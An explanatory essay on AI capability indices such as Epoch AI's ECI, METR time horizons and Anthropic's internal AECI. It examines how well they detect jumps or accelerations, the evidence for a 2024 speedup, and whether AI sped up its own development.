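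This approach also has weaknesses. A rating describes what a question seems to demand of a person, but a language model may solve it differently, for example by remembering something similar. One of the scales rates how unusual a question is, partly to allow for this. The ability estimates also depend on questions with the same rating being about equally hard. If the level-5 questions in one collection are harder than those in another, a model's estimated ability will still depend on which collection it was tested on. The 15 models are also all old now, and measuring current ones would take many more questions at level 5 and above.

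### What a rise in the index can mean

Under most of these explanations, a higher index score still reflects a real gain in ability. If a developer uses ten times the compute and the model improves on dozens of benchmarks, the extra compute made the model more capable. The same is true of better data and methods. A factor that correlates strongly with model size can still measure ability, just as children's reading skill is real even though age predicts it.

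Whether scores rise together because of a general ability, overlapping skills or mutualism affects how far gains should extend to tasks outside the index. If there is a real general ability, a model that gains 10 points should also improve at work unlike any of the benchmarks. If the benchmarks only sample overlapping skills, the model should improve at new work only to the extent that the work uses those skills. Under mutualism, gains can spread to other skills, but only if those skills are still developing. The evidence doesn't decide between these accounts, so a rise in the index is better evidence of improvement on tasks similar to its benchmarks than on very different ones.

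Test preparation is the explanation that can make a rise in scores misleading. If familiarity with the format added 7 percentage points to a new model's score on every benchmark, roughly as it did on MMLU, the model's ECI would rise by about 3.5 points, or three months of progress at the average pace. This estimate assumes benchmarks with WeirdML's slope and scores near the middle of the range. The index would look the same if the model had become that much more capable.

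Preparing models for the benchmarks probably doesn't explain most of the long-term rise, because the index also correlates with METR's time horizons, which aren't among its benchmarks. It could easily explain a gap of a few points between two models, especially if only one developer trained its model for the benchmarks they share. Testing both models in an unfamiliar format would help show whether the gap is real.

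## How well an index can detect a jump

A jump is a one-off rise in capability, whereas an acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope of the trend line. On a plot of ECI against release date, a jump looks like a step, with the new model above the old line and later models following a parallel line higher up. An acceleration produces no step, but each new model tends to lie further above the old line than the last.

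Single benchmarks can't reliably show either pattern. Ho and colleagues point out that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may be misleading, because we don't know how steeply scores on each one rise with capability or how their difficulties compare. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and almost two and a half years on WeirdML.

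### Telling a jump from an acceleration

The first unusual model isn't enough to tell which of the two has happened. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and the line rises 14 points a year. A new record came every seven or eight weeks on average, and the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

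Suppose the next record model lands 5 points above this line. It may have made a 5-point jump, or progress may have doubled in speed about four months earlier. These are the expected heights above the old line, in ECI points:

| | First unusual model | Next record | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point jump | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubled slope | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

With a scatter of 1.2 points, the difference between two models' heights has a standard error of about 1.6. The extra 2 points expected from the next record could easily be noise, but the 4 points expected by the second probably aren't. It takes two or three later record models, or about four to five months, to tell a jump from a doubling of the slope. If the slope rose by only half, it would take about four models. These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the uncertainty in the old line.

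A jump by a single developer is harder to classify. If its rivals stay on the old trend, they need about four months to close a 5-point gap, and none of them sets a record until then. A plot of record-setting models would show a step followed by a period without new records, which could also mean that progress had stalled. Plotting each developer's models separately would help tell the two apart.

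Time horizons have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's task results with an item response model and found that four growth curves fit the results equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with one kind of accelerating growth.

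### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used invented data to test whether their method could detect an acceleration, since they could then know exactly when it began:

1. They drew a capability line that rises steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises several times as fast. Benchmark difficulties kept rising at the old rate.
2. They placed models at random dates along the line, for example 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, and added random noise.
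3. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. They estimated capabilities from these scores alone, as they would with real data.
5. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, letting the program choose the date of the bend. If the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected.

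At the baseline noise level, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one. This may be because very fast progress soon pushes scores above 95% on the simulated benchmarks, and the simulation discards those scores.

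The paper's example noise level is 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points, which is close to the real scatter of record-setting reasoning models. The simulation is easier than reality in other ways. Its models are scored immediately on randomly chosen benchmarks, whereas real models often have few scores at first, and their developers choose some of the benchmarks. The simulated noise also follows a bell curve, while Ho and colleagues' real errors passed only one of four statistical tests for that shape.

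#### False alarms

When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. This would raise a prior probability of 10% to at most 23%. That maximum would be 44% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% with the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest replacing it with established time-series methods.

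Jumps are hard to detect reliably partly because the program can put the bend wherever noise makes the slopes before and after it look most different. A bend near the end of the data also has few models after it. With three record models at the usual spacing and scatter, the slope has a standard error of nearly 6 points a year, compared with a trend of 14.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection or miss smaller accelerations. Ho and colleagues used a threshold of 2 on real data. A true doubling falls exactly at that threshold, so noise largely determines whether it is detected.

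#### What the method would do with a jump

The simulations tested only accelerations, so the two-to-three-month result doesn't apply to jumps. A jump could still trigger the method, which would misclassify it as an acceleration. Suppose a model scored 5 points above the trend seven and a half weeks after the previous record. The top ECI score would have risen 7 points in that time, equivalent to 49 points a year, or more than three times the old slope. If later models improved at the old rate, the rise over the first year would be only 19 points, about 1.4 times the old slope. The method might detect an acceleration in the first weeks but no longer detect one months later.

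Gradual accelerations are another untested case. In their summary of the work, Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more continuous than a line with a single bend.

### Scores near the ceiling

Epoch AI notes that a wide range of ECI values correspond to similar benchmark scores when those scores are near 0% or 100%. The table uses the ECI formula to convert changes in a single benchmark score into changes in capability, measured in ECI points.

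| Change in score | Slope 0.08 (as on WeirdML) | Slope 0.21 (as on ARC-AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% to 91% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 98% to 99% | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 28.9 | 11.0 |

On a test with 100 questions, going from 98% to 99% takes one more correct answer. With the shallower slope, that answer corresponds to a gain of about 9 ECI points, or more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. The index could therefore show a false jump because of a lucky guess, or miss a real one because of a badly worded question.

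The index doesn't convert scores one at a time like this, and the Bayesian fit gives little weight to scores near the ceiling. With a slope of 0.08 and a noise level of 0.1, a single score of 50% determines a model's ECI to within about 5 points, but a score of 99% determines it only to within about 25 points. When a score is near the ceiling, the estimate depends mostly on the model's other scores. If those are near the ceiling too, the data can show that the model is very capable but not how far ahead it is.

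Scores on some difficult tests are already near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A successor could gain at most 2 percentage points on any of them, however much better it was.

Errors in a benchmark lower its ceiling further. If 5% of the questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, even a perfect model will score about 95%. The ECI formula doesn't account for this, so if such a benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, its results alone couldn't place any model more than 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

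#### How to count a perfect score

If Epoch AI clipped perfect scores to 99% instead of 99.9%, the capability implied by one perfect score alone would fall by about 29 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, or 11 points on one with a slope of 0.21, even though the model's answers were the same.

The Bayesian version reduces this effect because it allows for noise. With a slope of 0.08 and a noise level of 0.1, the most likely capability given only that score would differ by about 10 points between the two caps. But the cap still matters because the fit uses the logarithm of the distance from 100%. That logarithm is −6.9 for a score of 99.9%, −4.6 for 99%, and minus infinity for a perfect score.

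This is consistent with the sensitivity to clipping that Tim H found in November 2026. The choice should matter most for models with several perfect scores and few in the middle range, and a model that has made a large jump is especially likely to have that pattern of scores.

### When a model is too strong to get a score

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, but once it qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. The rule avoids rating a model only on results near the floor or ceiling, but it could also exclude a model far ahead of the others.

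With ARC-AGI's slope, a model scores between 10% and 90% only if its capability is within about 10 points of the benchmark's difficulty. With WeirdML's slope, the limit is about 27 points. Suppose the hardest benchmarks available all have a difficulty of 165 and ARC-AGI's slope. A model with a capability of 174 on the ECI scale would score about 87% on each and qualify for an ECI, but a model with a capability of 180 would score about 96% and not qualify.

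In practice, benchmarks vary in slope and difficulty, so a model would need a larger lead to be excluded this way. Still, a very large jump could first appear as a missing value. Someone watching for jumps should check for leading models that have many benchmark results but no ECI.

#### The first model to do well on a new benchmark

Harder benchmarks can bring a very strong model back into the measurable range, but their difficulty is uncertain at first. If the best existing model has an ECI of 150 and scores 5% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty could be 164 or 187, depending on its slope. A new model that scores 50% would then be 14 or 37 points ahead.

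If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues suspect, it may also overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on them. That model's estimated lead would then shrink as other models reached the middle of the score range, making the benchmarks' difficulty easier to estimate. The model's scores on other benchmarks limit this error, so a jump is more credible if it also appears on benchmarks whose difficulty is well established.

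### The first weeks after a release

People usually want to know about a jump as soon as a model comes out, when it has the fewest scores. Four scores are enough to calculate an ECI, but one unusual result then has a large influence. In a robustness check, Ho and colleagues included models tested on fewer benchmarks. The overall results changed little, but more models had estimated capabilities far above or below what the researchers expected.

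A model's estimated score can be very uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has an ECI of 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The record when it came out was GPT-5's 150. Qwen3-Max's central estimate is 6 points below that record, but its interval extends to nearly 8 points above it.

#### Selective reporting

Some of the earliest scores come from the model's developer, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may pick results that make a model look better. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

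In Ho and colleagues' data, developer-reported benchmarks raised capability estimates by about 3 ECI points, a difference that could have been due to chance. But that test compared whole sets of benchmarks and didn't cover a model's first few weeks, when its developer may supply a larger share of its scores.

A false jump appears when developers' choices benefit one release more than its predecessors, for example because the developer has tuned the test setup more carefully. A constant bias wouldn't have this effect. If developers' choices add 3 points to every new model's score, the whole trend line moves up by 3 points and its slope stays the same.

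The test setup can change a score greatly. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, had recorded two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the foundation's standard test software at maximum reasoning effort, and the higher one from a setup with a "provider adapter". OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. If ARC-AGI-3 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the two scores imply capabilities 30 ECI points apart, which is more than two years of progress at the recent pace. Scores on other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the model's ECI, but comparing the model with a predecessor tested in the standard setup could still be badly misleading.

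### Release dates

The plot dates each model by its release, which may come months after the model was finished. Holding back a finished model for six months reduces its lead over the trend at release by 7 points. If a developer holds back several models and then releases only the strongest, the plot shows one large step, even though capability may have risen gradually inside the company.

A new model's distance from the trend line is more informative than its lead over the previous record. The ECI record rose by 6 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, but on trend it would have risen by almost 4 points in those three months. Most of the rise was ordinary progress that accumulated over a longer gap than usual between records.

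Short gaps between releases can be just as misleading. OpenAI released o3 only 16 days after Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3's ECI was 2.4 points higher. That is an annual rate of 55 points, four times the trend. But the two developers had been working in parallel, so the gap doesn't show how long the improvement took.

### The smallest jump one release could reveal

Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of growth at the recent pace, so a jump worth one or two months of progress would fall well within it.

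To judge whether a model is above the trend, we also need to know how uncertain the trend is. Epoch AI calculated a 90% prediction interval for the next record model by refitting the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line. For 12 November 2026, the trend was 168.0 and the interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1.

To fall outside the interval, a model released that day would therefore have to score about 6 points above the trend, or five months of extra progress. Record-setting models typically beat the previous record by about 2 points, so this one would need to beat it by roughly 8.

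Even a model above the interval might not indicate a jump, because the interval is built so that about 5% of record models would land above it with no change in the trend. At about seven records a year, the chance of at least one such model in a given year is around 30%, assuming independent errors.

In September 2026, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, a new record but almost exactly on the trend line. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the upper edge of the interval. A score there is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a jump. The comparison is also rough, because the interval uses data from 1 September and later refits may have shifted the scale.

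The Bayesian version that Barry describes makes it easier to compare two models directly. But steady progress also produces new records, so a high probability that a new model beats the old record doesn't show that there was a jump. A test for a jump would have to compare the model with the trend line, refitting the line in each posterior draw.

Better measurement could lower the 6-point threshold considerably. If the 13 models' ECI values were exact, the threshold would be only about 2.5 points above the trend, due to scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope. The rest comes mostly from uncertainty in the ECI values. More mid-range scores on varied benchmarks would reduce that uncertainty.

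Later models can also reveal a jump that was too small to see at first. If a model and the next three record-setters all scored about 3 points above the old line, none would stand out on its own, but their average would be about three standard errors above the line, ignoring uncertainty in the ECI values. At the usual pace of releases, this evidence would be available about five months after the jump.

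## The 2024 acceleration and whether it is real

The one clear change of pace in capability indices so far came in spring 2024, when the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast as before. Enough models have come out since then that noise is no longer the main worry. It is harder to tell whether the models began improving faster or the tests changed.

### A bend in spring 2024

Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on real scores and found a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of 2 that they required for a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. Since the method often raised false alarms in simulations, this result alone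 is weak evidence of an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with ECI values for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend through the 17 models that set a record on release, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
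| Pace after the bend (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Even the low end of the ratio is above 1. But a bent line has two more parameters than a straight one, and its advantage under the Bayesian information criterion was a factor of only 5.7, which would raise a 50% prior belief in the bend to 85%. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than the straight one about 80% of the time on this criterion and 90% on the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, such as exponential growth.

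The evidence on the earlier pace is thin. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend, and their ECI values have 90% intervals between 13 and 33 points wide. Resampling the models doesn't account for the uncertainty in those values.

### The bend came before reasoning models

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The gap could be explained by the fitted line being continuous, which means it can bend but can't jump. If reasoning models jumped 3 points above the old line in September and then improved by 15.5 points a year, their line extended backwards would meet the old one in April. A jump in September can therefore look like a bend in April.

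However, non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. Epoch AI later estimated that the record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The estimate for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning models gained 11. Without GPT-4, a line through the same non-reasoning models rises by nearly 11 points a year, so reasoning models would have improved only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models.

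There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, although its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. But the comparison shows that the bend could partly reflect a slow year at the frontier after one unusually strong release. Progress picked up again before reasoning models existed, so reasoning training can't explain the initial pickup.

The evidence for a jump is stronger. The reasoning models' trend line starts in September 2024, about 5 points above the non-reasoning line, whether or not GPT-4 is included. DeepSeek's models provide a more direct comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 and released less than a month after it. R1's ECI is 139.7 and V3's is 133.1, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

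### Forecasts from eight curves

A curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves on data they hadn't seen. The report compared eight:

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|
| Straight line | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own straight line |
| Line with at most one bend | It changes once or not at all |
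| Line with a logarithmic term | It keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, predicted everything after it, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the next six months. The report applied it to four measures of capability:

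| Measure | Data | First forecast uses data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmark averages | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks timed on people | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | Single questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML index | Single tasks from WeirdML's second version | January 2025 | No acceleration |

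The two custom indices use two-parameter item response models, so every question has its own slope. The WeirdML version also adjusts for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score isn't possible.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One kept only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, either holding it flat between records or joining the records with straight lines. Joining them prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

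Across the three measures that accelerated, the reasoning split predicted best. It combines a one-off jump with a trend roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Epoch AI tested this ranking by dropping single observations, or blocks of days, and checking which curves then predicted better than the reasoning split. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

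This is better evidence than a bend fitted to past data, but Epoch AI included the split between reasoning models and other models after reasoning models had pulled ahead. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to use it. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that arrived within months of each other, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

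The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they don't show that progress accelerated in every field. Developers have targeted both fields, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but it also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

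### Is the faster pace temporary?

A new method might raise capability quickly for a few years before its gains slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-curves, one for base abilities and one for reasoning. In this fit, base abilities grew fastest in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to grow fastest soon after the paper's publication in February 2026. If this is right, sustaining the pace would take another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

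The paper checked its curves only against the data used to fit them, so the fit alone is weak evidence of a plateau. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then flattens. The ECI shows no such flattening so far. The records set in September and November 2026, described in the previous section, were on or above the earlier trend line. The paper doesn't forecast the ECI, but the ECI has closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons.

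### Did the tests change?

Gregory Lewis (2026) offers a different explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the essay that compares the ECI's scale to IQ. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. Most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models would be expected to do well. If the index moved from general tests towards tests of reasoning, a steady trend could bend upwards.

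Lewis used the benchmark slopes as evidence. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Without the penalty that keeps the fitted parameters small, the ratio is about 2. Harder benchmarks also tend to be steeper.

The set of tests changed substantially. In Ho and colleagues' data, 22 benchmarks date from 2024 or later, and only one, GPQA Diamond, from 2023. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that the eight benchmarks most closely tied to its older question-answering ability had no scores for models released after mid-2024. The index therefore measures models from before and after the bend largely on different tests.

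#### What steeper slopes can and cannot do

A steeper benchmark doesn't distort the trend unless something else also goes wrong. In the earlier example with models P, Q, R and S, one benchmark was twice as steep as the other, but the two models tested on both were enough to place all four correctly. The ECI fit works the same way with many more models.

The penalty in the least-squares fit could produce some of the apparent acceleration. Suppose newer benchmarks are really twice as steep as older ones, but the penalty reduces the fitted ratio to 1.5. The fit would then overstate distances between models on the newer benchmarks by about a third relative to distances on the older ones, so steady progress would seem to speed up by a factor of 1.3. That error is substantial, but much smaller than the estimated speedup of 1.85 or 1.95. The calculation is rough because the penalty also affects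 the capabilities and difficulties.

The choice of skills tested could have a larger effect. Suppose knowledge and reasoning both improved by 8 points a year until 2024, when reasoning sped up to 18 points a year while knowledge stayed at 8. Tests that draw equally on both would show a new pace of 13. Tests that depend 80% on reasoning would show 16, and pure knowledge tests would show no acceleration. In this example the acceleration is real, but its size in the index depends on which benchmarks people built.

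Lewis sees some support for his view in Epoch AI's other measures. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so its set of tests didn't change, and its slope is fairly shallow. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 is MATH Level 5, whose slope is 30–40% lower than those of the later ones. The bend also looks smaller there than in the ECI, though Lewis admits he may be seeing what he would like to see.

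However, the shift he describes from knowledge tests to reasoning tests can't easily explain the bend in the mathematics-only index, because MATH Level 5 already required multi-step reasoning. Some slopes also don't fit the pattern. ARC-AGI dates from 2019 and has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML dates from 2025 and has a slope of 0.08.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and describes the comparison of slopes as ad hoc. He had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself, and the cutoff at 2024 was arbitrary. The same slopes would appear if newer benchmarks were better at separating models and the index correctly accounted for that. Older benchmarks' slopes might also look shallow because most of their scores come from recent models, which score close to the maximum.

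### METR's time horizons

METR's results seem to independently confirm the acceleration. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's time horizons may have shortened from 7 months to 4 in 2024, which would make growth 75% faster. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

Lewis argues that METR's measure may have the same flaw as the ECI. The easiest quarter or so of its tasks come mostly from SWAA, a set of very short software actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a set of longer software tasks. Models' raw scores began to rise faster once they passed about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks end.

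Long tasks could separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row to go right. Suppose a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points, but its score on tasks with 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed, rises from 12% to 36%.

But a sharper test doesn't automatically produce a longer horizon, because the horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, not on how steeply it falls. The distortion arises because METR fits one curve per model across both kinds of task. If the two kinds need different slopes, fitting a single curve can shift the 50% point.

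In Lewis's example, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%, although the model now looks more capable. That is a loss of about 0.4 doublings. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4 adds about 1.3 doublings a year, so an error of this size would cancel about four months of the extra growth. One model is too few to settle the matter, but this flaw looks too small to explain an acceleration that has lasted for years.

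The two measures could still share a bias towards reasoning tasks, so they confirm each other less strongly than two unrelated measures would.

### The assumed curve and the size of a point

Lewis objects more generally that the distances between models come from the link function, the assumed curve that converts scores into capability. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why scores on science questions, video games and software repairs should all rise with capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would still rank the models but would not show how far apart they are.

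He concedes that changing the curve for all benchmarks at once would not change the broad pattern. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, which contain no information about the distances between models. This correlation supports a general rise, but it is compatible with either steady or accelerating growth, since a straight line and a line whose slope doubles halfway along correlate at 0.99.

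The bend would disappear entirely only if a point above an ECI of about 127 represented just over half as much progress as a point below it. If the scale were distorted this way, every group of models should seem to speed up after passing 127. The best open-weight model passed it in July 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight record rose 19 points in the 17 months before that and 18 points in the 17 months after.

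That is some evidence against a distortion that depends only on a model's level. It isn't decisive, because open-weight developers were catching up with GPT-4 in the earlier period, and their real progress may have slowed just as the scale stretched. The open-weight record also shows no lasting acceleration of its own, although it jumped when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

### Replies and possible checks

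One reply to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the close relationship between the ECI and METR's horizons partly validates both. Lewis agrees that it supports the idea that some models are more capable in general, but he thinks it is weak evidence of how much capability a given number of points represents. Two scales can rank models in nearly the same order and still exaggerate the same stretch of progress.

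The checks published so far mostly don't address his argument. Epoch AI resampled the models and varied how it prepared the data, but used the same benchmarks for the ECI. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, but measured the effect on the average pace rather than on the 2024 acceleration. They also found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the scores as well as the S-curve, but did not use that line to test for the acceleration again.

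Several further checks would be more informative:

- **Other curves.** Refit the index with several link functions and see whether the bend survives. Simulations could show how much the curves would have to differ between benchmarks to create a false one.
- **Older benchmarks only.** Score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it came out, or let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.
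- **Similar slopes.** Use a set of benchmarks that cover the whole range of difficulty but are about equally steep.
- **Amount of reasoning.** Rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires, then hold the mix constant over time.

If the bend disappeared with another reasonable curve, that would be strong evidence against it. Finding that it remained would be weaker evidence in its favor, because every version of the index would still rely on benchmarks that lean towards reasoning.

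Using only older benchmarks has the opposite problem, because many are saturated and could fail to show an acceleration that really happened. For a similar reason, Lewis did not refit the index on subsets of benchmarks. The data are already sparse, and removing more could hide the bend without showing that it was false. Running the old question-answering tests on current models would fill a gap in the data, but the best models of 2024 already scored around 90% on most of them.

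### What remains of the finding

Reasoning models probably brought a real jump. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 doesn't depend on a trend line or on how quickly models improved in 2023. The size of the jump, 5 to 7 ECI points, is less certain, since a set of benchmarks with less mathematics and coding might show a smaller one.

There is good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming has been faster since 2024 than in the year before. The size of the speedup is much less clear. The usual estimate, about twice as fast, depends on a few early models with very uncertain scores, especially GPT-4, and on benchmarks designed while reasoning models were improving.

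The evidence for an equal acceleration in general capability is weak. The ECI can't distinguish faster progress across all fields from faster progress in the fields its newer benchmarks emphasize, and the one measure with a fixed set of unusual tasks showed no change in the rate of progress.

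## Capability indices at the frontier in 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 did the same on the public index. Each time, people had to judge within weeks whether capability had jumped. By November, leading developers were also debating which measure of capability they should use to decide when to slow down.

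### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic introduced its index, the AECI, in the Mythos Preview system card, a document that reports a model's test results and safety assessments. The AECI uses Epoch AI's formula but has far more benchmarks, with hundreds in total, mostly private. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and counts the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

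Anthropic fits the public and private results together so that all the benchmarks share one difficulty scale. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of results, so a handful of unusual scores could shift one set relative to the other. Anthropic therefore warns readers not to compare AECI values with public ones. Fable 5.2 has an AECI of 179.4 but scored 174 on the public index at release.

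The AECI also has few benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest models precisely. Most were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score has wide error bars. Anthropic calculates the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method may make them too narrow. If the index behaves like a plain average, dropping a random fifth of the benchmarks produces only about half the variation that an entirely new set would. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

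### The slope-ratio test

To test for an acceleration, Anthropic kept each model's best configuration and dropped every model that didn't set a new high. It then split the remaining models at a chosen break point, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic repeated this with a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A set of notes on the system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes from Anthropic's chart, in AECI points a year:

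| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out about two months apart. At a slope of 67.4 points per year, two months yields a gain of 11 points, which would have taken eight and a half months at the earlier pace. If Mythos Preview's score were 4 points too high, the slope would fall to about 43 and the ratio to 2.8. The other two ratios use more models and are more credible, but Mythos Preview is the last point in those fits too.

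Anthropic's mistake with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchor doesn't affect these ratios, because stretching the whole scale multiplies both slopes by the same amount. False alarms are a more serious concern, because the test closely resembles a method that Ho and colleagues tried on simulated data. Their method detected accelerations 38% of the time when there were none.

Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break at first. This is a good check for false alarms, but Anthropic gives no numbers from it. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview appears to be above the old trend and that later models might not continue the steeper slope.

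### Was AI speeding up its own development?

For its safety policy, Anthropic needed to know whether AI itself had doubled the pace of progress. It gives four reasons for thinking not:

- The researchers behind the gains that Anthropic could identify said they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are sensitive.
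- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI came from older models. This clears Mythos Preview, but it leaves open whether the older models contributed.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times as much uplift.
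- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries didn't hold up. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and some consisted of carrying out a person's plan reliably.

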